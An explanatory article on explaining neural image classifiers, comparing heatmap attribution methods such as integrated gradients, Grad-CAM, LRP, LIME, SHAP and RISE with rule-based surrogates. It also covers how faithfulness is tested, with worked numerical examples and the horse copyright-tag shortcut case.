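# Faithfulness and readability of explanations for neural image classifiers: heatmaps compared with symbolic rules

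## What an explanation of an image classifier is meant to do

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a label, such as "horse" or "teapot", to a picture. Most current ones are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and store what they learn as millions of numbers, so they give a label without a reason. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have built many methods that try to supply a reason after training, called a post-hoc explanation. Some methods produce a heatmap, an image-sized map of scores showing which pixels contributed to the label. Others produce rules, which are if-then statements about things in the picture.

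People want explanations of image classifiers for different purposes. A developer wants to know whether the classifier relies on the right features. A scientist may hope to learn something from a classifier that already works well. Someone affected by an automated decision may be legally entitled to a reason. In each case, the explanation has to be true of the classifier and readable by a person. These are separate requirements, and much of the research on explanations concerns how far a method can meet both.

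### From pixels to a label

A picture enters a network as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for colour, and these pass through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative results with zero. The result is the unit's activation. The last layer produces one score per class, and training adjusts the weights so that the correct class scores highest as often as possible.

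A convolutional network begins with layers of filters. A filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the image and computes a weighted sum of the pixels at each position. For example, a three-by-three filter with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right gives a sum of 0 over an even grey area. The sum is 3 where the left column covers black pixels (0) and the right column covers white ones (1), so this filter detects one kind of vertical edge. Its outputs across the whole image form a grid called a feature map. Filters in the next layer slide over feature maps instead of pixels and can respond to combinations of edges, and later layers can respond to combinations of those.

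*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examines a small network that plays the video game Breakout. Its input is four grey frames of 84 by 84 pixels. The first layer has 32 filters of eight by eight, which move four pixels at a time and so produce 32 feature maps of 20 by 20. Two more convolutional layers produce 64 maps of seven by seven, or 3,136 numbers. In the last two layers, every unit receives every number from the layer below. These layers reduce the 3,136 numbers to 512 and then to four scores, one per game command. A convolutional image classifier can have the same structure, with classes in place of commands.

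Filters in the last convolutional layer of a neural network sometimes respond to things a person can name. Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), whose *NeSyFOLD* method turns such a network into rules, give the example of filter 54, which responds to bathtubs. A rule can then read, roughly, "bathroom if there is a bathtub and no bed". A filter rarely matches one kind of object so exactly, and may respond to both cabinets and doors.

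*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which uses attention layers instead of the stack of sliding filters. The network first cuts the image into square patches, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16. A learned projection turns each patch into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the network adds a learned code for the patch's position. It also adds one extra entry, the class token, to the sequence. The attention layers then mix information between all the entries, in proportions that depend on their content, and small networks between these layers process each entry separately. After the last layer, a final step computes the class scores from the class token alone.

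A convolutional network has the neighbourhood structure of the image built into every layer, and a feature map shows where in the image its filter responded. In a vision transformer, any patch can influence any other from the first attention layer on, and the network has to learn the spatial relations between patches from data. Heatmaps make sense for both designs, but methods that build rules out of filters, such as NeSyFOLD, start from a convolutional network.

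One cannot read the reason for a classification directly from the network in either design. In *Symbols and Neurons*, a review of 273 studies on symbolic explanation, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026) attribute this partly to knowledge being spread over many parameters and partly to the compounding effect of nonlinear steps. They add that high-capacity networks can learn correlations that predict the label but mean nothing to users.

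### The horse and the caption

The best-known example of such a correlation is in PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs that was for years a standard test of object recognition. About a fifth of its horse pictures have a copyright tag near the lower left corner. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the pictures came from an automatic crawl of Flickr, and neither organisers nor participants noticed the tags for many years.

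Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on this collection. The first was a Fisher vector classifier, an older, non-neural design that summarises statistics of small image regions and feeds them to a linear classifier. The second was a convolutional network first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. They performed almost equally well on horses, with an average precision (a score for ranking true horse pictures above the rest) of 80.45 per cent for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.60 per cent for the network. But the network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the corner with the tag.

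The researchers then cut the tag out of a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the car a horse. Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually watching its trainer's reactions.

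Suppose someone asks why the Fisher vector classifier labelled a tagged photograph "horse" and receives two explanations, one highlighting the caption and the other highlighting the horse's outline. Most people would find the outline more convincing, even though the classifier relied on the caption.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the classifier actually uses to reach its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. The caption is a faithful explanation with little plausibility, and the outline is the reverse. But the same outline would be a faithful explanation of the neural network, so a reader cannot tell whether a heatmap is faithful by looking at it more closely. In this case, the edited pictures made it possible to tell.

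In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that research on language systems should separate faithfulness from plausibility, which they find many papers blur. In their example of the harm, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the system's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not include human judgments of an explanation's quality, because a person able to judge would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

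Another quality of an explanation is its readability, which is how easily and correctly a person can understand and use it. The caption and the outline are about equally readable, since a person can take in either at a glance. A printout of every weight in the network would be perfectly faithful, but no one could understand it well enough to use it.

An explanation that helps users is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with these highlights than without them, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, even though the highlighted words would have played no part in the answer. Tests on users are valuable for other purposes, but they cannot replace tests of faithfulness.

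Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no matter. An explanation simplifies the classifier, so it loses something, and a determined critic will always find an input where the two differ. Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness judged by degree, so that an explanation can be faithful enough for a particular task or kind of input. A narrower definition makes such degrees easier to measure. *Confronting the Faithfulness Challenge with Post-hoc Model Explanations*, a workshop talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, counts an explanation as faithful if the importance it gives a feature indicates how much the output changes when that feature is removed. Cutting out the copyright tag was a test of this kind.

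Neural networks can also depend on watermarks and logos, as the older classifier did in the horse case. Lapuschkin and colleagues credit their network's good behaviour to its earlier training on ImageNet, but other networks have done worse. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) describes a neural detector that was trained to treat the PASCAL horses as anomalies among ordinary ImageNet pictures and also picked up the watermark. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found that CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, represented two pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because both had a logo in the corner. A classifier built on CLIP's features sorted eight kinds of truck with 85.0 per cent accuracy, which fell to 80.5 per cent when the researchers put a logo on every picture. This dependence is milder than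 the Fisher vector classifier's, but an ordinary accuracy score would not have revealed either one.

### One picture or the whole classifier

A heatmap is a local explanation, which concerns one picture, whereas a global explanation describes how the classifier behaves in general. Combining local explanations into a global one is not straightforward, because different features can matter in different pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues give the example of ships, where the wheelhouse matters in one photograph and the sails or the bow in another. Averaging all the heatmaps leaves a blob in the centre of the image.

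To address this, the researchers sorted heatmaps into groups by similarity. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horses fell into four groups: horse and rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and the hurdles of show-jumping courses. Anyone who had looked at only a few heatmaps could easily have missed one of these. The same procedure showed that the neural network also used a shortcut, recognising aeroplanes partly by the strips of padding added to make pictures square, which in aeroplane pictures are mostly plain blue. The researchers had already looked through the heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without spotting this.

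A rule set is a global explanation because the same rules apply to every picture. It can also give a local explanation of how one picture was classified, by identifying the rule that fired and the facts that made it fire.

Explanations also differ in whether they are added to a finished classifier or built into it. Some classifiers are readable by design, at least while they stay small. For example, a person can follow the questions in a decision tree to its answer. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for readable models, roughly on the ground that their explanations are automatically faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to verify like any other. Many researchers had treated attention weights in language models as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on their faithfulness.

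The same rules can be a post-hoc explanation of one classifier and part of another, as in NeSyFOLD. Padalkar and colleagues learn rules from a trained network, then replace the layers above the last convolutional layer with those rules, which assign the label. The rules are the final step of this hybrid's decision but only approximate the original network, so a claim about one classifier does not carry over to the other.

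### A teapot explained twice

Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024), in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, use teapots and vases to argue for rules over heatmaps. For a photograph of a teapot whose spout points to the right, a heatmap for the label "teapot" might highlight the spout and the handle. Under their example rule, a picture shows a teapot if it contains a spout and a handle that both count in favour of the label, and the spout is to the right of the handle.

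The heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it is. A warm patch over the spout could reflect its shape, its colour or the glaze. *Towards Human Understandable Multi Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025) likewise argues that people need to know what a model has detected as well as where. A heatmap also can't show how parts are arranged, because it scores each region separately. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that reading a heatmap as faithful assumes that the parts of the input contribute independently. That assumption fails if teapots are distinguished from vases by the position of one part relative to another.

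The rule does express the arrangement, but it holds only for teapots turned to the right, as Finzel and colleagues acknowledge, so a full account of the class needs more rules. Its words may also be wrong, because a person or procedure had to decide that a certain filter means "spout", and a rule with a mistaken name reads just as smoothly. The heatmap avoids this risk because it needs no names. An explanation in words is also not necessarily readable. Stan and colleagues stress that the number of conditions, the logical form and the choice of names all affect whether people understand a rule set.

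### Counting agreements

Rules like the one for teapots usually come from a surrogate, a simpler model trained to imitate the classifier, whose own workings then serve as the explanation. Because a surrogate assigns labels too, researchers can check how often it gives the classifier's label. That share is its agreement fidelity:

agreement fidelity = number of images on which surrogate and classifier give the same label ÷ number of all images

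Suppose a classifier and the rule "teapot if the spout is right of the handle, otherwise vase" both label the same ten pictures.

| Pictures | What they show | Classifier's label | Rule's label | Same label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | teapots facing right | teapot | teapot | yes |
| 6 | teapot facing left | teapot | vase | no |
| 7 and 8 | plain vases | vase | vase | yes |
| 9 and 10 | vases with a handle on the left and a spout-like lip on the right | teapot | teapot | yes |

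The classifier and the rule agree on nine of the ten pictures, so the agreement fidelity is 0.9. The calculation doesn't use the pictures' true contents. The classifier is right on eight pictures and the rule on seven, but pictures 9 and 10, where both are wrong, still count in the rule's favour. They should, because a surrogate has to reproduce the classifier's mistakes as well as its successes. Correcting those two mistakes would make the rule better at detecting teapots but lower its fidelity to the classifier.

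Finzel and colleagues use this measure, as do many other papers on rules, which often call it simply "fidelity". It measures only a narrow part of faithfulness, because two systems can give the same labels for different reasons. It can't be applied to a heatmap, which doesn't assign a label, so researchers have had to devise other tests for heatmaps.

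## How attribution methods compute a heatmap

An attribution method scores each pixel or region of a picture by how much it contributed to the label. Some methods calculate how much the class score would change if a pixel changed slightly, some divide the score among the pixels, and others hide parts of the picture and record how the score changes. These are different quantities, so two heatmaps of the same classification can disagree even if neither contains an error. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method relies on assumptions, and that a heatmap means little to a reader who doesn't know the assumptions behind it.

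The main methods date from 2013 to 2018. In the formulas below, x is the picture as a list of numbers, xᵢ is one of them (one colour value of one pixel), and f(x) is the network's score for the class in question.

### The plain gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. In such a classifier, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but a linear function approximates it for pictures very close to x. The weights of that function are

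wᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

where ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the score changes when xᵢ changes slightly and everything else stays the same. All these rates together form the gradient. One backward pass through the network computes it, with the same algorithm that training uses to adjust the weights. Each pixel has three colour values and so three rates, and the heatmap shows the largest of the three, ignoring plus and minus signs.

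A gradient heatmap takes little compute and is as detailed as the picture, but it is often noisy. It may also cover only the most distinctive part of an object, so when Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to locate objects, they needed a separate colour-based procedure to spread the highlighted area over the rest of the object. A later variant, SmoothGrad, reduces the noise by adding random noise to many copies of the picture and averaging their gradients.

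### Saturation and integrated gradients

Averaging doesn't remove a more basic problem, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate with a network that has a single input:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

Suppose a model has a single input, x, and its score rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the curve is flat, so the gradient is 0 and a gradient heatmap would show x as irrelevant, even though the score would be 0 without it.

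If a picture contains so many stripes that fading them slightly leaves the score for "zebra" unchanged, the stripes get a gradient near zero. This is called saturation. The gradient correctly measures the effect of a tiny change, but most people who look at a heatmap want to know what the stripes contributed to the score.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, adds up gradients on the way from a starting picture to the actual one:

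IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here x′ is the starting picture, called the baseline, which is usually all black. As α goes from 0 to 1, the baseline gradually blends into the real photograph. The integral is the average gradient with respect to pixel i along the way, and the factor in front is the total change in that pixel. In practice, a program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient over 20 to 300 steps.

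For the one-input network, with x = 2 and x′ = 0, four evenly spaced steps are enough:

| α | Blended input | Gradient there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.375 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.625 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 0.875 | 1.75 | 0 |

The average gradient is 0.5 and the input changed by 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals f(2) − f(0). The attributions of all pixels always add up to the difference between the classifier's score for the picture and its score for the starting picture. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness.

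The weak point is the starting picture. If it is black, any pixel that is black in the photograph has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0 and gets a score of zero, even if the classifier recognises the animal by its black patches. Sarpong and Commey show how much the starting point can change the result, using the function f = x₁ × x₂ with both inputs equal to 1. Starting from (0, 0), each input gets ½. Starting from (1, 0), the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. Each result is correct for its own starting point. Another problem is that the half-faded pictures along the way may look like nothing in the training data, and training does little to determine how a network behaves on such inputs.

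### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on the feature maps inside the network instead of on pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose the last convolutional layer because its filters respond to things like object parts while its maps still record where in the picture they responded. The method first gives each feature map a weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) × Σₚ ∂f/∂Aₖ(p)

Aₖ(p) is the activation of filter k at position p, and Z is the number of positions. The weight αₖ is therefore the average gradient over the map, or roughly how much the class score rises when filter k responds more strongly. The method then adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part:

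L(p) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(p))

Suppose one filter responds to spouts, with activation 4 in the top right cell and a weight of 0.5 for "teapot". Another responds to flowers, with activation 3 in the bottom left cell and a weight of −0.2. The weighted sum is 2 at the top right and −0.6 at the bottom left. The last step sets the negative value to 0, so the heatmap highlights only the spout. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because they probably belong to other objects in the picture, and found the maps located objects less well without this step.

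Grad-CAM separates classes well. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, it highlights the cat for the label "cat" and the dog for the label "dog", while some older gradient-based methods give nearly the same heatmap for both. Grad-CAM generalises the earlier class activation mapping (CAM), which worked only for networks that average each feature map just before the final scores.

Grad-CAM heatmaps have low resolution. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last feature maps have 14 by 14 cells, so for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels each cell covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels. Stretching this grid over the photograph produces smooth blobs, which can make the method look more precise than it is.

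The averaging step can also hide evidence. Suppose the score equals a filter's activation on the left minus its activation on the right. The gradients are +1 and −1, which average to 0, so the filter disappears from the heatmap even though it alone determines the score. A later variant, HiResCAM, avoids this by multiplying each activation by its own gradient before adding up the results.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

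Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the class score as a quantity to hand back through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Lapuschkin and colleagues computed their horse heatmaps this way. The method, LRP for short, follows a conservation rule: the relevance in every layer must add up to the same total, f(x). Each unit passes its relevance down to the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

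Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₕ aₕwₕⱼ) × Rⱼ

Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j in the upper layer, aᵢ is the activation of unit i in the lower layer, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection between them. The sum in the denominator runs over all units h that feed unit j, and the outer sum adds up the relevance that unit i receives from every unit above it.

If a unit with relevance 10 received contributions of 3 and 2 from its inputs, it passes relevance of 6 and 4 back to them. If the contributions were 6 and −1, it passes back 12 and −2, which still add up to 10. The second input lowered the unit's activation, so it gets negative relevance. An LRP heatmap can therefore show evidence against a label as well as for it.

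The shares become very large when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 6 and −5.9, the denominator is only 0.1, and the same unit passes down 600 and −590. A common remedy, the ε-rule, adds a small constant to the denominator. This makes the shares smaller, but they no longer add up exactly. Other rules give extra weight to positive contributions, and practitioners often use different rules in different layers.

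Bach and colleagues stress that conservation alone does not determine a unique heatmap. Their example divides a linear classifier's score among the pixels in proportion to the absolute size of each term. The pixel values still add up to the score, but they all have the same sign as the prediction, so no pixel can count as evidence against the label.

Sundararajan and colleagues also object that two networks can give the same output for every possible picture and still get different LRP heatmaps, because the rule depends on how their layers are built. They argue that credit for an output shouldn't depend on implementation details. This objection is strong if the aim is to explain which inputs produce which outputs, but weaker if the aim is to describe the computation inside one particular network, since those details are part of that computation.

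### LIME

The remaining methods do not need access to the classifier's internals. They change the picture, run the classifier again and measure how the score changes. The simplest, occlusion, slides a grey square across the picture and records how far the score drops at each position.

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, hides many combinations of regions instead. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first divide the picture into super-pixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. The program then produces many versions of the picture with random sets of super-pixels greyed out, and the classifier scores each one. Finally, it fits a linear function to these scores:

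g(z) = w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ

Here zᵢ is 1 if super-pixel i is visible and 0 if it is grey, w₀ is a constant, and wᵢ is the coefficient that becomes the super-pixel's score in the heatmap. The program chooses the coefficients that minimise

Σ_z π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where the sum runs over all sampled versions z, and f(z) is the classifier's score for version z. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) makes versions close to the original count for more. D is the distance between the altered and the original picture, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. To keep the explanation short, LIME allows only a limited number of super-pixels to have a coefficient, ten in the image example that Ribeiro and colleagues give.

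A coefficient is supposed to tell how much the score changes when one region disappears. It can do so only if the linear function comes close to the classifier's real scores. Suppose a classifier gives "teapot" a score of 1 if it detects a spout or a handle, and 0 if it detects neither. If all four versions of the picture have equal weight, the best fit has a coefficient of 0.5 for each part:

| Spout | Handle | Classifier's score | Linear fit |
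|---|---|---|---|
| visible | visible | 1 | 1.25 |
| visible | grey | 1 | 0.75 |
| grey | visible | 1 | 0.75 |
| grey | grey | 0 | 0.25 |

The fit is wrong in every row. In this classifier, hiding one part changes the score by 0 or 1, never by 0.5. If σ is so small that the last row hardly counts, the other three rows give both parts a coefficient of 0. The spout's importance therefore depends on a setting that is not part of the classifier, and the coefficients describe only the fitted function.

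Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is highly nonlinear even near the picture. They suggest measuring the fit on the sampled versions and showing the result to the user, who otherwise can't tell from the heatmap whether the fit was good. Because the sampling is random, two runs on the same picture can also give different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that LIME's fitting process adds its own uncertainty.

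### SHAP and RISE

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, replace LIME's adjustable weights with a rule from game theory. Their method, SHAP, treats the regions of a picture as players who jointly earn the class score, and pays each player its Shapley value:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S of regions that leave out region i. Here d is the number of regions in the picture, |S| is the number in S, and the exclamation mark means a factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1). v(S) is the classifier's score when only the regions in S are visible and a replacement value, such as grey, fills the rest. The second bracket is the rise in the score when region i is added to S. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the regions in S appear before region i when regions appear in random order.

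For the teapot classifier that accepts either part, the first part added raises the score from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each part comes first in half of the orders, so each gets ½. The equally weighted LIME fit also gives ½, but here the number has a definite meaning even though no linear function fits the classifier. It is the part's average contribution over all orders.

An exact calculation needs the score for every possible set of regions, which is 2ᵈ sets. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 regions, and a vision transformer's 196 patches are far beyond it. KernelSHAP therefore samples some of the sets and fits a linear function as LIME does, but with the weight

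π(z) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, s) × s × (d − s) ]

where s is the number of visible regions and C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s regions out of d. The weight is infinite when all regions are visible or all are hidden, so the fit has to match those two scores exactly. With every possible set included, the coefficients equal the Shapley values.

SHAP doesn't specify what should replace a hidden part of an image. A grey patch may create a picture unlike any in the training data, while a second model must generate a realistic filling, and the two choices lead to different values. Shapley values can also differ from integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with both starting at 0. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because it is the smaller input all along the path,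 while the Shapley values are ½ each. They call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, do without both super-pixels and a linear fit. They object that super-pixels may not match the regions the classifier responds to. Their program darkens random parts of the picture thousands of times and averages the masks, weighted by the scores:

S(i) ≈ 1/(N × p) × Σₙ f(x ⊙ Mₙ) × Mₙ(i)

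N is the number of masks, and p is the average share of the picture that a mask leaves visible. Mₙ(i) is the value of mask n at pixel i, from 0 for black to 1 for unchanged, and x ⊙ Mₙ is the picture multiplied by mask n. A pixel scores high if the classifier's score tends to be high when that pixel is visible.

To make each mask, RISE draws a coarse grid of zeros and ones, enlarges it smoothly and shifts it by a random amount. Switching single pixels on and off would produce speckled pictures and an enormous number of possible masks. In one example, a network detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

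RISE is slow because it runs the classifier once for every mask, and using too few masks leaves random blotches in the heatmap. A pixel with no influence gets roughly the average score over all masks rather than zero, so only differences within one map are meaningful.

### Vision transformers and current comparisons

These methods are several years old, but researchers still compare new ones with them. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses integrated gradients and RISE as comparisons on a vision transformer and two convolutional networks. *Playing the network backward* (2026) includes the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and several versions of LRP in its comparisons. *DD-CAM* (2026) is compared with Grad-CAM and five related methods on both convolutional networks and transformers. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues,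 2026) applies 13 methods, including LIME and a gradient-based form of SHAP, to one convolutional network and seven transformers.

The gradient, integrated gradients and methods that hide parts of the image work on a vision transformer without changes. Grad-CAM needs a substitute for feature maps, so implementations arrange the patch tokens back into a grid. In the original design, the network predicts the class from the class token alone, so the patch tokens get no gradient at the last layer's output. Implementations therefore take the patch tokens from an earlier point in the last block.

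Transformers also offer a heatmap of their own, made from the attention weights, which set how much each entry draws on every other. Attention rollout combines these weights across layers:

Rₗ = ½ (Aₗ + I) Rₗ₋₁

Aₗ is the table of attention weights in layer l, and Rₗ is the combined table up to layer l. The identity matrix I represents the information each entry keeps from the previous layer. The row for the class token gives the heatmap. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, calls such maps potentially misleading because a patch can receive a lot of attention without mattering for the label. Rollout also ignores the nonlinear steps between attention layers and gives the same map for every class.

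Relevance propagation needs new rules for attention because the network multiplies two computed quantities there. AttnLRP, now a common baseline, splits the relevance equally between them. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) also sends relevance to the positional encodings of the image patches, which earlier versions ignored. Its maps cover whole animals in images where AttnLRP highlights scattered patches. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) compares its own maps, which show evidence both for and against a class, with those from attention rollout and LRP.

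Newer transformers that merge patches or restrict attention to small windows cause further problems for relevance propagation. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) applied existing relevance rules to five such networks and found that the total relevance either fell to exactly zero or grew several times over. The heatmaps still highlighted the object, so the failure could not be seen by looking at them. For each of four basic operations, they define a rule that conserves total relevance, and they combine these rules to cover whole networks.

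Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT, a transformer with a simplified form of attention, because the strongest point in the heatmap often misses the object. *Does Explainability Transfer?* gives the more convincing explanation, since it rests on a direct measurement. It reports that the network's seven-by-seven final feature map has unusually even activations because every cell draws on the whole picture. *HiLRP*, by an overlapping team, instead attributes the failure to the lack of a final feature map.

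### What no heatmap can express

Some limits apply to every method, because a heatmap gives only one number for each location in the image. *Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts* (2019) lists a feature's value among the things that highlighting captures only partly or not at all. If a classifier separates sleeping from waking faces, the heatmap may highlight the eyes in both cases without showing whether the classifier detected an open eye or a closed one, so the viewer infers this from the photograph.

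It is even harder for a heatmap to show that a feature's absence mattered. If a classifier chooses "vase" because there is no spout, the heatmap has no spout pixels to colour. Negative scores don't help, because they mark features that are present and count against the label. Methods that hide regions can't find the reason either, because they never test what happens when a spout is added.

A heatmap also cannot show whether a classifier relies on the number of parts. A classifier might recognise a clover by its three leaves or by the texture of any single leaf, and the heatmap could show three bright leaves in both cases. Nor can a heatmap show that a classifier relies on a property of the whole picture. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a decision that no selection of super-pixels can explain.

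A heatmap also can't show how pieces of evidence combine. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes heatmaps as "first-order" information, which marks single features but not the groups that work together. For example, if a teapot classifier requires only a spout or a handle, each part gets a Shapley value of ½ in a picture that shows both. If the classifier requires both parts, each still gets ½, because whichever part is added second raises the score from 0 to 1. The two heatmaps are identical, although the classifiers give different answers for every picture that shows only one of the parts.

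Extensions of SHAP and integrated gradients can score pairs of regions and so distinguish the two classifiers. But 196 patches form 19,110 pairs, too many to show on one photograph.

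## Testing whether a heatmap is faithful

The most common tests of faithfulness remove the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest and measure how far the class score falls. They automate the kind of edit that exposed the copyright tag in the horse example.

### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two such tests, deletion and insertion, in the same paper as RISE. The deletion test has four steps:

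1. Rank all pixels by their heatmap score, highest first.
2. Replace the top few per cent with a fixed value, such as black, and run the classifier on the result.
3. Repeat with the next few per cent until nothing of the picture remains, and record the probability of the original class each time.
4. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed, and take the area under the curve.

The deletion test removes pixels from the image, highest-ranked first, and measures the area under the curve of the class probability. If the heatmap is faithful, the probability should fall quickly, so a small area is good. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores the original pixels in the same order. The probability should then rise quickly, so a large area is good.

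Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.90 for "teapot", and a program deletes pixels in five steps, once in the order given by heatmap A and once in the order given by heatmap B:

| Pixels removed | Probability, heatmap A | Probability, heatmap B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

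Each step adds a strip 0.2 wide, whose height is the average of the probabilities at its two ends. For heatmap A, the area is 0.2 × (0.70 + 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.075 + 0.05) = 0.265. For heatmap B it is 0.505, so A does better because its area is smaller. If restoring pixels in A's order raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.45, 0.75, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.90, A's insertion area is 0.685.

Both tests use only the heatmap's ranking of the pixels, so a heatmap that scores the spout 51 and the handle 49 gets the same result as one that scores them 99 and 1.

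The two tests can also give conflicting results for the same heatmap. Suppose the teapot classifier needs only a spout or a handle, and a heatmap correctly highlights both. Removing the spout first doesn't lower the score, because the handle is still there, so the deletion curve stays high for a while. Inserting the spout alone brings the score to its maximum. If the classifier needs both parts, the deletion curve falls at once and the insertion curve rises late. Some researchers therefore report the insertion area minus the deletion area.

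The values that replace missing pixels also affect the result. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may label an oval piece of a photograph on a plain canvas "balloon". They start the insertion test from a blurred picture because blur creates no sharp edges. For deletion, they replace pixels with a constant value, since a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred patch contains from its surroundings.

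### Unfamiliar pictures and retraining

The main objection to both tests is that a photograph with parts removed is unlike anything in the training data. If the score falls, the classifier may have lost the evidence it relied on, or it may just behave erratically on unfamiliar images.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, correctly labelled 76.68 per cent of intact ImageNet test pictures. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with the mean colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. But a new network trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information was evidently still there, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such pictures.

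Their remedy is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). A program computes a heatmap for every training and test picture, replaces the top-ranked pixels with the mean colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered pictures. If the new network's accuracy is low, the removed pixels carried information that the remaining ones couldn't supply. The researchers repeated this with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the pixels removed. For comparison, they removed pixels chosen at random and pixels chosen by a simple edge filter, neither of which uses the network.

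They first tested the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They ranked the 12 useless features first, the worst possible order, and removed features in that order. When they did not retrain the model, accuracy still fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained it, accuracy stayed level until 75 per cent of the features were gone and the useful ones began to be removed.

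Three popular methods, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, did worse than random removal on all three collections of photographs. (Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network.) Averaging the maps from noisy copies of an image, as SmoothGrad does, didn't help. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random removal. One squares each map before averaging, and the other, VarGrad, takes the variance of the maps.

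ROAR takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 rankings, which required 540 modified datasets, and trained five networks for each ranking and removal level. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels with three repeats, which required 120 training runs. That was too many for ImageNet, so the researchers used CIFAR-10, a set of very small images in ten classes.

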